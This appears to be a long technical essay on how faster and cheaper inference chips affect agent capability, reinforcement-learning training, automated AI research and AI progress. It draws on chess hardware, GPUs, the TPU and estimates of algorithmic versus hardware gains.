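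Extra tokens help most when something can check the answers. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submitted answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it was not. A coding agent can check its work by running its program. Someone who asks for medical advice usually has no such check, so getting a hundred answers may be little more useful than getting one.

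The cost of further gains can rise steeply, as it did in tests on unsolved mathematical problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five models each tried every problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem, and a proof counted only if a program could verify it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further, less systematic attempts with Astra and larger budgets. All the attempts together solved five problems and cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run.

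Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts, for $47 to $271 each. The most expensive solution to any of the five cost $1,384. Astra tried most of the other 63 problems two to five times and failed every time. So at these budgets, most problems were either solvable for a few hundred dollars or not solvable by the model at all. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the number of solved problems had risen to 17 by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI gives no costs for the outside solutions, so they could reflect a better model, more computation or both.

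The budget, rather than speed, limited the attempts in the benchmark run. Astra's two solutions took 15 and 16 hours, and at the same rate of spending, the $300 budget would last about 20 hours. Cheaper tokens would have allowed longer attempts, but faster tokens at the same price would only have used up the budget sooner.

Many separate attempts can provide much of the benefit of a large budget, without one long attempt. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared long sessions with independent attempts of which only the best counts. If *n* + *m* attempts come from the same agent, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of *n* beats the best of *m* with odds of *n* to *m*. Ten times as many attempts therefore win ten times out of eleven. On the Elo scale, best known from chess, this is a gain of 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

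Liu and colleagues gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as writing faster programs for GPUs. With smaller budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so they were making good use of their earlier work. With the largest budgets, all of them gained less than independent attempts would have. On one packing problem, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat both one long session and ten short ones. Strong human contestants, by contrast, kept improving for days in programming contests.

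Independent attempts at a task can run in parallel on ordinary chips, so a user without a deadline gains more capability from cheap tokens than from fast ones, which cost more. Speed matters when the user would run out of time before running out of money. An agent that generates tokens without interruption for 72 hours produces 14 million at 54 tokens per second and 194 million at 750.

### Training a model on its own attempts

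In reinforcement learning, cheaper inference can improve the model itself. The model uses inference to attempt a batch of tasks, a program or another model scores these attempts (called rollouts), and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch.

Generating rollouts usually takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 49% for ordinary answers and 58% for long chains of reasoning, and cites earlier measurements of 70%, 85% and over 90%. All these figures are for synchronous training, in which each update waits for every rollout in the batch. *PEARL* (2026) reports 81.8% for a small coding agent, even though the rollouts had four times as many GPUs as the training. In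 experiments by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), tools accounted for little of the rollout time, and decode took up a larger share as contexts grew.

Amdahl's law limits the benefit here too. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes a run in which generation became 1.77 times as fast and the whole training step 1.41 times as fast, with no visible loss of accuracy. Before the speedup, generation took 65–72% of the step time in the study's two settings, so even eliminating it would have made the steps only about 2.9 to 3.6 times as fast.

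Speed per user is especially useful for the slowest rollouts. In one batch that *EfficientRollout* (2026) analyses, 99% of the rollouts finished within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. Running more rollouts in parallel on extra chips of the same kind would not shorten that wait, but a chip that generates text faster for each agent would.

These shares may not hold for newer training methods. *psRL* (2026) describes methods in which rollouts branch like a tree, or the trainer cuts each rollout into many overlapping samples. The trainer then has more text to process, so faster rollouts alone are no longer enough.

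### The limit on updates in sequence

If every update has to wait for the previous one, training can't finish faster than this:

minimum time = number of updates × tokens in the longest rollout ÷ speed per user

Suppose the longest rollout in each batch has 500,000 output tokens. Generating it takes 2.3 hours on chips that produce 60 tokens per second and about 8 minutes on chips that produce 1,000. A thousand updates then take at least 96 days on the slower chips and 6 on the faster ones. The advantage is smaller if the rollouts also use tools. If tools take 28.7% of the rollout time on the slower chips, they add 39 days in both cases, for totals of 135 and 45 days.

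The training runs that researchers have described in detail have much shorter rollouts. In one of the agent experiments in *Libra* (2026), the average rollout grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens during training. At 60 tokens per second, generating 11,500 tokens takes just over three minutes, so a thousand updates with rollouts of that length could finish in little more than two days. The limit becomes serious only as developers train agents on much longer tasks.

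Asynchronous training reduces the time chips spend waiting for slow rollouts. One group of chips generates rollouts continuously while another updates the weights. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a system in which the trainer starts an update as soon as enough rollouts have finished and periodically sends new weights to the generating chips, so neither group has to wait for the slowest rollout. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system that trains on rollouts from several versions of the model at once.

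The drawback of asynchronous training is that the trainer learns from the behaviour of an older model. If it makes an update every 8.7 minutes, a rollout of 2.3 hours is 16 updates out of date when it finishes. The thousand updates in this example then take about 6 days on the slow chips, as long as strictly sequential updates take on chips almost 17 times as fast, provided there are enough slow chips to fill each batch in time.

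Outdated rollouts can harm the model. In *GAC* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights scored 53.8% with synchronous training. At a lag of 16 updates, it scored 4–5 points lower with earlier correction methods, but 53.7% with the study's own correction. At a lag of 32, training with the standard method collapsed, while the study's correction kept training stable at both lags. Chance alone doesn't explain such collapses. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), training failed at the same batch with every random seed.

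These models are small, and nobody has shown publicly how well the corrections work on the largest ones. Fast chips reduce the need for the corrections. At 1,000 tokens per second, the 500,000-token rollout finishes before the next update is due. But *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that rollouts also become outdated while they wait for the trainer. The remedy for that part of the lag is better scheduling.

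With asynchronous training, total output and its price matter more than speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve training jobs with more than 80 million rollouts, which used up to 8,576 GPUs for inference and 1,920 for training. If new inference chips each did 1.8 times as much work, about 4,760 could replace the 8,576, and the developer would need 36% fewer chips overall. The developer could spend the savings on more rollouts or harder tasks.

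Longer rollouts can quickly use up such savings. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the rollout. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on long chains of reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. A pass-or-fail rollout of 500,000 tokens would yield at most one bit in total. In the *Libra* experiment, rollouts became 4.6 times as long during a single run, which would more than cancel an 80% improvement in tokens per dollar.

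Training also places demands on a chip that ordinary use doesn't. Chips that generate rollouts must load new weights repeatedly, which rules out designs with the weights fixed in their circuits. Gholipour and colleagues warn that generation and training software can compute different probabilities for the same token from identical weights, which distorts the weight updates. Using one type of chip for rollouts and another for training could make these differences harder to avoid.

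### AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems can do part of the work of AI researchers, faster inference could speed up the search for better models. In an early and modest example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, takes this idea much further. In it, AI systems automate AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. In the supporting calculations in *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) assumes that the leading company will have its own specialised inference chip, with 720 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a cost of ownership of $600,000. That is about six times the bandwidth per dollar of the Nvidia chip that Dean expects for the same year.

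In the forecast, the company uses 6% of its computing capacity, mostly on such chips, to run 300,000 copies of its model at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year. Cerebras already serves GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, though that model may be smaller than the one in the forecast.

The special chip plays a smaller part in the scenario than it might seem from these numbers. It has twice the bandwidth of an H100 for the same arithmetic capacity, so without that advantage the company could run half as many copies at the same speed. Over the year, the copies' total output rises less than fourfold, from 69 million to 258 million tokens per second, while the assumed boost to the pace of research rises from 4-fold to 2,000-fold. Almost all of that increase must therefore come from better models rather than more or faster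 tokens.

The main objection to the scenario is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computation as well as thought. Dean's forecast allows for this by raising the share of computing capacity used for experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. The share used to run AI researchers rises from 1% to 6% over the same period but goes no higher, because a larger share would leave too little capacity for the researchers' experiments.

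The better thought can replace experiments, the less serious the bottleneck is. For example, better planning might let a laboratory learn as much from fewer or smaller runs. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more thought can largely make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is zero, extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

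*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computation and labor from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computation became cheaper relative to salaries, these companies bought much more of it per employee. If research progress depends on total computation, this pattern gives an elasticity of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, which made tests at nearly full scale more expensive. If progress depends on the number of those tests, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

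The two estimates imply very different gains from faster inference. Suppose thought and experiments count equally at the start, and new chips multiply the amount of thought by ten while computation for experiments stays the same. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the combined research effort grows 4.6-fold with an elasticity of 2.58 and not at all with an elasticity of zero. With an intermediate value of 0.5, it grows 1.8-fold and could at most double, however fast the chips became.

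Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of how much computation went into research. They assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-scale tests constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also in doubt because it changed when they took the size of training runs into account, which should not have happened if total computation were the right measure.

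Amdahl's law applies to human researchers as well as to an agent's tools. If AI systems can do only some parts of research, the rest has to wait for people, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that additional inference then becomes less valuable.

Within these limits, fast chips may do more for research than cheap ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for duplicated work among researchers working in parallel, so doubling the effort yields less than double the progress. Two agents running at once may test the same idea, whereas one agent working twice as fast can use the result of its first test to choose the second. Dean likewise expects companies to shift somewhat in 2028 from running more copies towards running faster ones, as each additional copy adds less.

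Inference chips could also ease the shortage of computation for experiments. Reinforcement learning experiments consist largely of rollouts, so the same chips can speed up both AI researchers and the experiments they run. The chips help much less with experiments on new ways to train a model from scratch, which depend on arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that difference persists, the number of AI researchers that companies can run will keep growing relative to the number of experiments they can run.

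## Did earlier specialised chips bring capabilities forward?

Engineers have built special hardware for AI since at least the early 1980s, when Belle, a chess machine from Bell Laboratories, reached master level. We can judge whether such hardware brought a capability forward by comparing when people achieved it with when they would have done so on general-purpose machines. By this test, custom chips brought a computer's victory over the world chess champion forward by roughly one to nine and a half years. GPUs probably saved more time for neural networks, but they were designed for graphics. Google's first TPU mainly made existing models cheaper to run. Several other machines had little effect, though some were very fast.

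### Deep Blue's chess chips

On 11 May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Like other chess programs, it searched through possible moves and replies to a certain depth, scored the positions it reached, and chose the move with the best outcome against good play. It ran on 30 ordinary IBM processors and 480 chips that could only play chess. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), by the chips' designer, describes how they divided a search 12 moves deep, counting each player's moves separately. The processors handled the first eight moves in software, and the chips handled the last four, which contained more than 99% of the positions.

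Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions per second. A general-purpose computer needs up to 40,000 instructions to examine one position, so it could have needed to run 8 trillion instructions per second to match that speed. Even with 4,000 processors, each would have had to run two billion instructions per second, at a time when PC processors ran at about 300 megahertz. According to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a leading PC chess program examined at most 20,000 positions per second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

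If PCs had closed that gap only by doubling in speed every two years, they would have needed until about 2024. They took much less time because programmers wrote better programs. Hsu reports that in 1998 (printed as 1988, evidently a mistake) a PC program beat Viswanathan Anand, then the world's second-ranked player, by 4.5 to 1.5 in fast games. Anand still beat the same program at normal speed. In late 2006, the program Deep Fritz, on standard PC processors, beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in a match at normal speed. The chess chips therefore saved at most nine and a half years and probably at least one.

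Hsu ranked chess knowledge above speed. Kasparov was level with an earlier Deep Blue after four games of their first match in 1996, then found its weaknesses and won the last two. For the rematch, Hsu's team put as much chess knowledge as it could into the chips. More software work could have made the system two to four times as fast, but the team spent that effort on chess knowledge instead.

PCs in the mid-1990s were fast enough to match Deep Blue, but nobody knew how to write a program that good. IBM's chips made up for the missing knowledge with brute-force search. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Stockfish, a leading program of 2020, would match Deep Blue on a PC from 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives Stockfish a rating of about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 PC, compared with 3,400 on modern hardware.

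Specialised chips had no visible effect on the progress of ordinary chess programs. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program's rating on standard hardware from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of normal progress. The one jump it singles out, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress and came partly from faster test computers.

### GPUs and AlexNet

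In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs. Its developers had trained it on GPUs, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes AlexNet as the tipping point for deep learning on GPUs.

Most of the ideas behind AlexNet were decades old. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, to 1963. Researchers first combined it with convolutional networks, the type of network AlexNet is, in 1989. Hooker blames the delay in putting these ideas to use largely on CPUs, which pass data to and from memory through a narrow channel and were too slow to train networks with many layers.

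Hooker's best evidence is a pair of experiments. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores. General-purpose machines could therefore already do the task, but only at a scale few laboratories could afford. Hooker estimates that microprocessor performance improved roughly a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010. At that pace, 16 cores would have needed 30 years to match the 16,000. That probably greatly overestimates the time GPUs saved, because better software would have helped and laboratories could have shared large clusters, but GPUs still seem likely to have saved several years.

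However, AlexNet ran on GPUs, whose development gamers had paid for, and not on chips designed for AI. Nvidia didn't add hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, which suits neural networks, until 2016, or Tensor Cores, which are units for multiplying matrices, until 2017, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). GPUs also weren't sufficient by themselves. Researchers had run neural networks on them since about 2004, and AlexNet also needed a very large collection of labelled photographs.

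### Google's first TPU

In 2013, Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks on CPUs. It designed the first TPU to avoid this expense and had the chip in use within 15 months of starting the project.

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same period, using six neural networks that represented 95% of the inference in Google's data centres. On average, the TPU was 13 to 15 times as fast as the GPU and 15 to 29 times as fast as the CPU, depending on whether the networks were weighted equally or by how much they were used. Its advantage over the GPU ranged from none on one network to 60-fold on another.

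The TPU had 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit integers, which are precise enough for most inference and need much less space and energy than the GPU's 32-bit units. It could also process large batches without making people wait too long. For one network, the developers required answers within 7 milliseconds. The GPU had to use small batches to meet that limit and reached only 37% of its maximum throughput, while the TPU reached 80% of its own. Memory limited the TPU's speed, as it does in decode today. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the TPU would have run about three times as fast with the GPU's memory.

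The comparison favours the TPU somewhat. The CPU results come from programs that used floating-point numbers. Google had written an 8-bit version for only one network, and it ran about 3.5 times as fast on the CPU. If the other networks gained as much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in performance per watt would fall from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. GPUs also quickly narrowed the gap in peak speed. Nvidia's later P40 could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's 92 trillion, though it used much more power.

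The first TPU mainly allowed neural networks to be used more widely. Google still trained its networks on GPUs and used the TPU only to run them. Without the TPU, voice search would have cost far more, but the speech recognition would have been just as good.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a human champion at Go, is a possible exception. One of its networks was among the six in the test. AlphaGo searched through possible moves, much as Deep Blue did, and used neural networks to guide the search and judge positions, so a faster chip let it consider more positions before each move. Jouppi and colleagues don't say which of the two convolutional networks in their test belonged to AlphaGo, but both ran about 25 times as fast on a TPU as on one K80 chip. A program can evaluate many positions in parallel, so DeepMind could in principle have used some 25 GPU chips in place of each TPU, which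 would have been expensive but would not have required years of waiting.

### Machines that led nowhere

Until the mid-1990s, many AI researchers wrote programs as logical rules in Lisp and Prolog. In the 1980s, companies sold Lisp machines, workstations with processors designed for Lisp, and Japan's Fifth Generation project set out to build parallel computers for logic programming. Hooker points out that this hardware was poorly suited to neural networks. That explains why it didn't help neural networks, which later succeeded, but not why it failed at the work it was designed for.

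Lisp machines lost their market mainly because general-purpose processors improved quickly. A new specialised chip had to recover its development costs while ordinary chips doubled in power every two years or so. The Fifth Generation project had a deeper problem. It relied on logical rules as the route to machine intelligence, and faster hardware could not make up for the limits of that approach. A related American company, Thinking Machines, built a highly parallel computer, the Connection Machine, in 1985 and went bankrupt after its government funding ran out.

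Chips designed for neural networks also failed, even when they were fast. Jouppi and colleagues describe SPERT-II, a group of 25 workstations that researchers began using for speech recognition in 1995. Their special chip ran neural networks 25 times as fast as an ordinary workstation and trained them 20 times as fast. The first TPU had about the same advantage, but SPERT-II brought no breakthrough. Researchers lacked the large data sets that later made bigger networks worthwhile. Hooker adds that the neural-network chips of the 1990s had no consumer market to cover the cost of designing each new version.

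In the 2010s, many designs for neural-network chips never got beyond research. Jouppi and colleagues note that the designers of the DianNao family completed detailed layouts but had no chips made. At a major computer architecture conference in 2016, all nine papers on neural-network accelerators dealt with convolutional networks. Such networks did well in contests like ImageNet but made up only 5% of the inference in Google's data centres. Other projects used FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure. Microsoft used them widely in its data centres, but getting the best performance meant writing long programs in a hardware-design language. Google started the TPU project with FPGAs but dropped them because they couldn't compete with GPUs.

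Software can also keep a competitive chip from gaining market share. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 12% faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic. They don't expect this to threaten Nvidia's dominance, partly because Nvidia's programming tools are better and more widely used.

Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, proposes a rule for when specialised circuits are worth their space on a chip. Let *S* be the share of the work that keeps producing better results with more computation. Lu assumes that this work has to run on programmable circuits, because its methods keep changing. Specialised circuits can do only the rest, but they do it *R* times as efficiently. Giving them a small fraction *x* of the chip saves (1 − *S*) × (*R* − 1) × *x* of the running time and costs *S* × *x*. The change pays off only if:

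*R* > 1 ÷ (1 − *S*)

Specialised circuits must be more than 10 times as efficient if 90% of the work keeps changing, and more than 20 times if 95% does. Lu's assumption puts narrow designs at a disadvantage from the start, but it reflects a real difference between the chess chips and the TPU. The TPU accelerated matrix arithmetic in general, so Google could use it for new kinds of networks as well as those of 2013.

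### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the history of neural networks to argue that a research idea can win a "hardware lottery", succeeding because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. On this view, specialised chips can speed up one line of research and slow down others.

One of Hooker's examples is capsule networks, a 2017 design that was supposed to recognise rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. A researcher who tries them can therefore run fewer experiments and may give up on them even if they are promising. Chipmakers have little reason to build hardware that suits them. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and says it pays off only if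 it is used for more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrate on models that already have many users.

The argument is hard to prove, as Hooker acknowledges, because nobody can observe how a failed idea would have done on better hardware. Capsule networks may be both slow on GPUs and no better than their rivals. AlexNet is stronger evidence, since much the same idea failed on CPUs and succeeded on GPUs, but data sets had also grown by then. SPERT-II suggests that suitable hardware isn't enough, because it gave neural networks a fast chip 17 years before AlexNet.

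Research also influences hardware design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can create a market for new chips by writing algorithms for them before they are widely available. Nvidia's Tensor Cores and the first TPU both followed the success of neural networks. If chipmakers mostly design for methods that have already succeeded, new chips may reinforce the success of those methods more often than they determine which methods succeed.

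Chips built for fast decode in agents could make today's models harder to replace. *Beyond Moore's Law* warns that hardware optimised for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion. Text diffusion models revise many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one, so they would probably gain less from a chip that gets its speed by reading the weights very quickly for each new token.

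### Special designs or steady growth?

Del Sozzo and colleagues analysed 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. The doubling times per dollar below are calculated from their annual growth rates.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Doubling time per dollar (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 1.43 | 2.0 |
| 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity | 73% | 1.27 | 1.7 |
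| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.29 | 8.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 | 9.2 |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 | – |

The row with sparsity includes a feature, introduced in 2020, that can double the speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero. All the speeds are theoretical peaks that real programs seldom reach. Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find prices for about a third of the GPUs.

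Other estimates of the trend differ mainly in what they count. Nvidia has claimed a 1,000-fold gain between 2016 and 2024, but this compares 16-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the newer one, and designers can't keep reducing the number of bits. Epoch AI found growth of only 36% a year in 16-bit arithmetic, because it included many other kinds of chips and treated Tensor Cores separately.

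That difference suggests that specialised units explain much of the growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores together made 16-bit arithmetic roughly ten times as fast. Growth of 62% a year over 18 years multiplies speed by about 6,000. Without the tenfold jump, speed would have grown about 600-fold, doubling in just under two years. That is close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. This calculation may understate the role of specialised design, because Nvidia kept enlarging the Tensor Cores in later generations.

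Deep Blue is the clearest case of a capability that arrived early because of a chip made for it, and its chips could only be used for chess. AlexNet depended on decades of growth in computing power as well as on the GPU's parallel design. Since then, specialised units have mostly been part of the steady growth in computing power, but Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that AI models' demand for computation doubles every 6 to 10 months. Over two years, that demand grows 5- to 16-fold while a GPU's 16-bit speed grows 2.6-fold, so developers have had to use many more chips or run them longer.

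GPUs have improved least in memory bandwidth, which agents need most. At the trend rates, a GPU's 16-bit arithmetic speed grows about 127-fold in ten years, but its bandwidth grows less than 8-fold. A specialised chip's lead in bandwidth should therefore last longer than a lead in arithmetic speed. The LPU has almost seven times the bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin. Ordinary GPUs would take about nine and a half years to close that gap at the average rate for all the GPUs in the study, or seven and a half at the rate of each year's best. They would close an equally large gap in 16-bit arithmetic speed in about four years.

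## How much of recent progress can be traced to hardware?

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Faster chips account for a fifth to a quarter of that growth, and the rest comes from using more chips and running them for longer. Better algorithms have probably contributed more to AI progress than faster chips have. When progress sped up in 2024, the timing matched new training methods more closely than any new chip.

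### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI splits the growth in training computation since 2018 into three factors, using the top ten models by training computation.

| Factor | Growth per year | Range (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | about two-fifths |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | about a third |
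| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | about a quarter |
| Training computation | 4.17-fold | 3.74–4.62 | all |

The factors multiply, so each share is calculated from the factor's logarithm. The three medians multiply to only about 3.6, because Epoch AI doesn't know every factor for every model. This total is also below the fivefold estimate, which covers only language models since 2020. If the fivefold estimate is right, faster chips account for about a fifth of the growth.

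If chips had not become faster, the same number running for the same time would have given growth of about threefold a year instead of 4.2-fold. This comparison may understate the chips' contribution, because developers buy more of them when they are better value. But value has improved no faster than speed. Figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues show that the amount of 16-bit arithmetic a dollar buys has grown 41% a year. Epoch AI's data on more than 500 AI supercomputers suggest a smaller gain. From 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost doubled annually, so performance per dollar rose only 25% a year. The rest of the growth came from higher spending by developers.

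According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on computing is still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In the same quarter, Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, shipped about 65% more TPUs than in the previous quarter, and their total computing power was twice as high. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful, which accounts for 28% of the growth in computing power on a logarithmic scale. That is close to the share of growth in training runs that has come from more powerful chips since 2018.

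Software has done little to raise the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Across the 22 models for which Epoch AI has data, this share rose about 10% a year. A forum post, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, finds that it varied less than twofold over six years, which fits that rate.

Training runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer would gain more by starting later with better chips and algorithms. If runs stop getting longer and the other factors keep growing at the same pace, training computation will grow 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold.

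These figures measure arithmetic in training, whereas chips for agents are mainly meant to speed up decode. Such chips can still affect training through rollouts, but the breakdown doesn't show that effect separately.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer needs only a third of the computation to match last year's model. *The Price of Progress* gives the lowest estimate of this rate, about threefold, and some estimates are much higher.

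*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The study then examines how much less computation later models need for the same capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizons instead.

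| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3-fold | – |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.9–37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | about 6-fold | 1–50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier models | about 9-fold | 3–40 |

The ranges are wide because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers measure how much capability has grown, subtract the part they attribute to computation, and credit algorithms with the remainder. Whitfill and colleagues' version of this calculation is:

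ln(algorithmic gain) = ln(growth of time horizon) ÷ *γ* − ln(growth of training computation)

Here *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when a developer uses 1% more training computation with the same algorithms. Its estimated value is 0.454, so ten times the computation makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If the horizon doubles every seven months and training computation grows 4.2-fold a year, the formula gives an algorithmic gain of 3.3-fold a year. A modest error in *γ* would change this result greatly, since a value of 0.3 gives 12.6-fold and a value of 0.6 gives 1.7-fold.

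Trends over time can't determine the value of *γ*, because computation and algorithms improved steadily over the same years. Comparing models within a family helps more. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models with much the same methods but very different amounts of computation, as did Alibaba with Qwen 2.5, so differences within each family mostly show the effect of computation. Whitfill and colleagues found similar slopes in both families across about four orders of magnitude, which is good evidence that more computation causes better performance. However, they used only these two families, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

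The estimates also assume that an algorithm's benefit is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this. It cites an estimate that algorithms improved efficiency more than 10,000-fold in ten years, or at least 2.5-fold a year. But most of the innovations it tested had small effects that didn't depend on scale. Together, these innovations gave less than a tenfold gain, about 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of computation.

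Two algorithmic changes help more as computation grows. Transformers replaced LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time, and developers adopted a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. A developer with few chips gains less from these changes, so some of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms would not have happened without more hardware. The measured rate of progress also depends on which old algorithm serves as the baseline.

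Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, make it even harder to separate hardware gains from algorithmic ones because they use more computation after training. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and that extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. In a study that compares only training computation, the resulting gain counts as better algorithms, even though it requires more chip time whenever the model is used. This part of progress depends directly on chips that can generate tokens quickly and cheaply.

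If algorithms would have improved just as quickly without more computation, faster chips account for only a small share of recent progress. When computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Chips getting 1.41 times faster each year account for about 13% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, or about 10% if algorithms improve sixfold. The chips' share is larger to the extent that algorithmic progress itself depends on computation.

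### What changed in 2024?

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points per year until April 2024 and by about 15 points per year afterwards. METR's time horizons began to lengthen about 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, a month before the change in METR's trend but five months after the change in the index.

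Ordinary models account for part of the early rise in the index. In Epoch AI's scores, the best model at the end of April 2024 had 127.3 points, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 132.3 in May. The size of this jump is uncertain because the range for Gemini's score is 125 to 134. The slow period before the jump also affects where a fitted line bends. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 had held the top position for about a year, longer than any model since.

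Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by fitting each to earlier AI models and checking its predictions for later ones. On three of the four measures, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with no fixed date for the change. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

Progress accelerated on the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. These three measures largely test programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools. A general benefit from faster hardware should have shown up there too, though Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning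 models.

The arrival of new chips matches the timing of the speed-up in capabilities less well. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, led by Nvidia's H100, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capabilities sped up while growth in new capacity slowed. The H100s may still have contributed after a delay. Reasoning models generate many rollouts in training and long answers in use, and both would have been much harder without the chips delivered in 2023.

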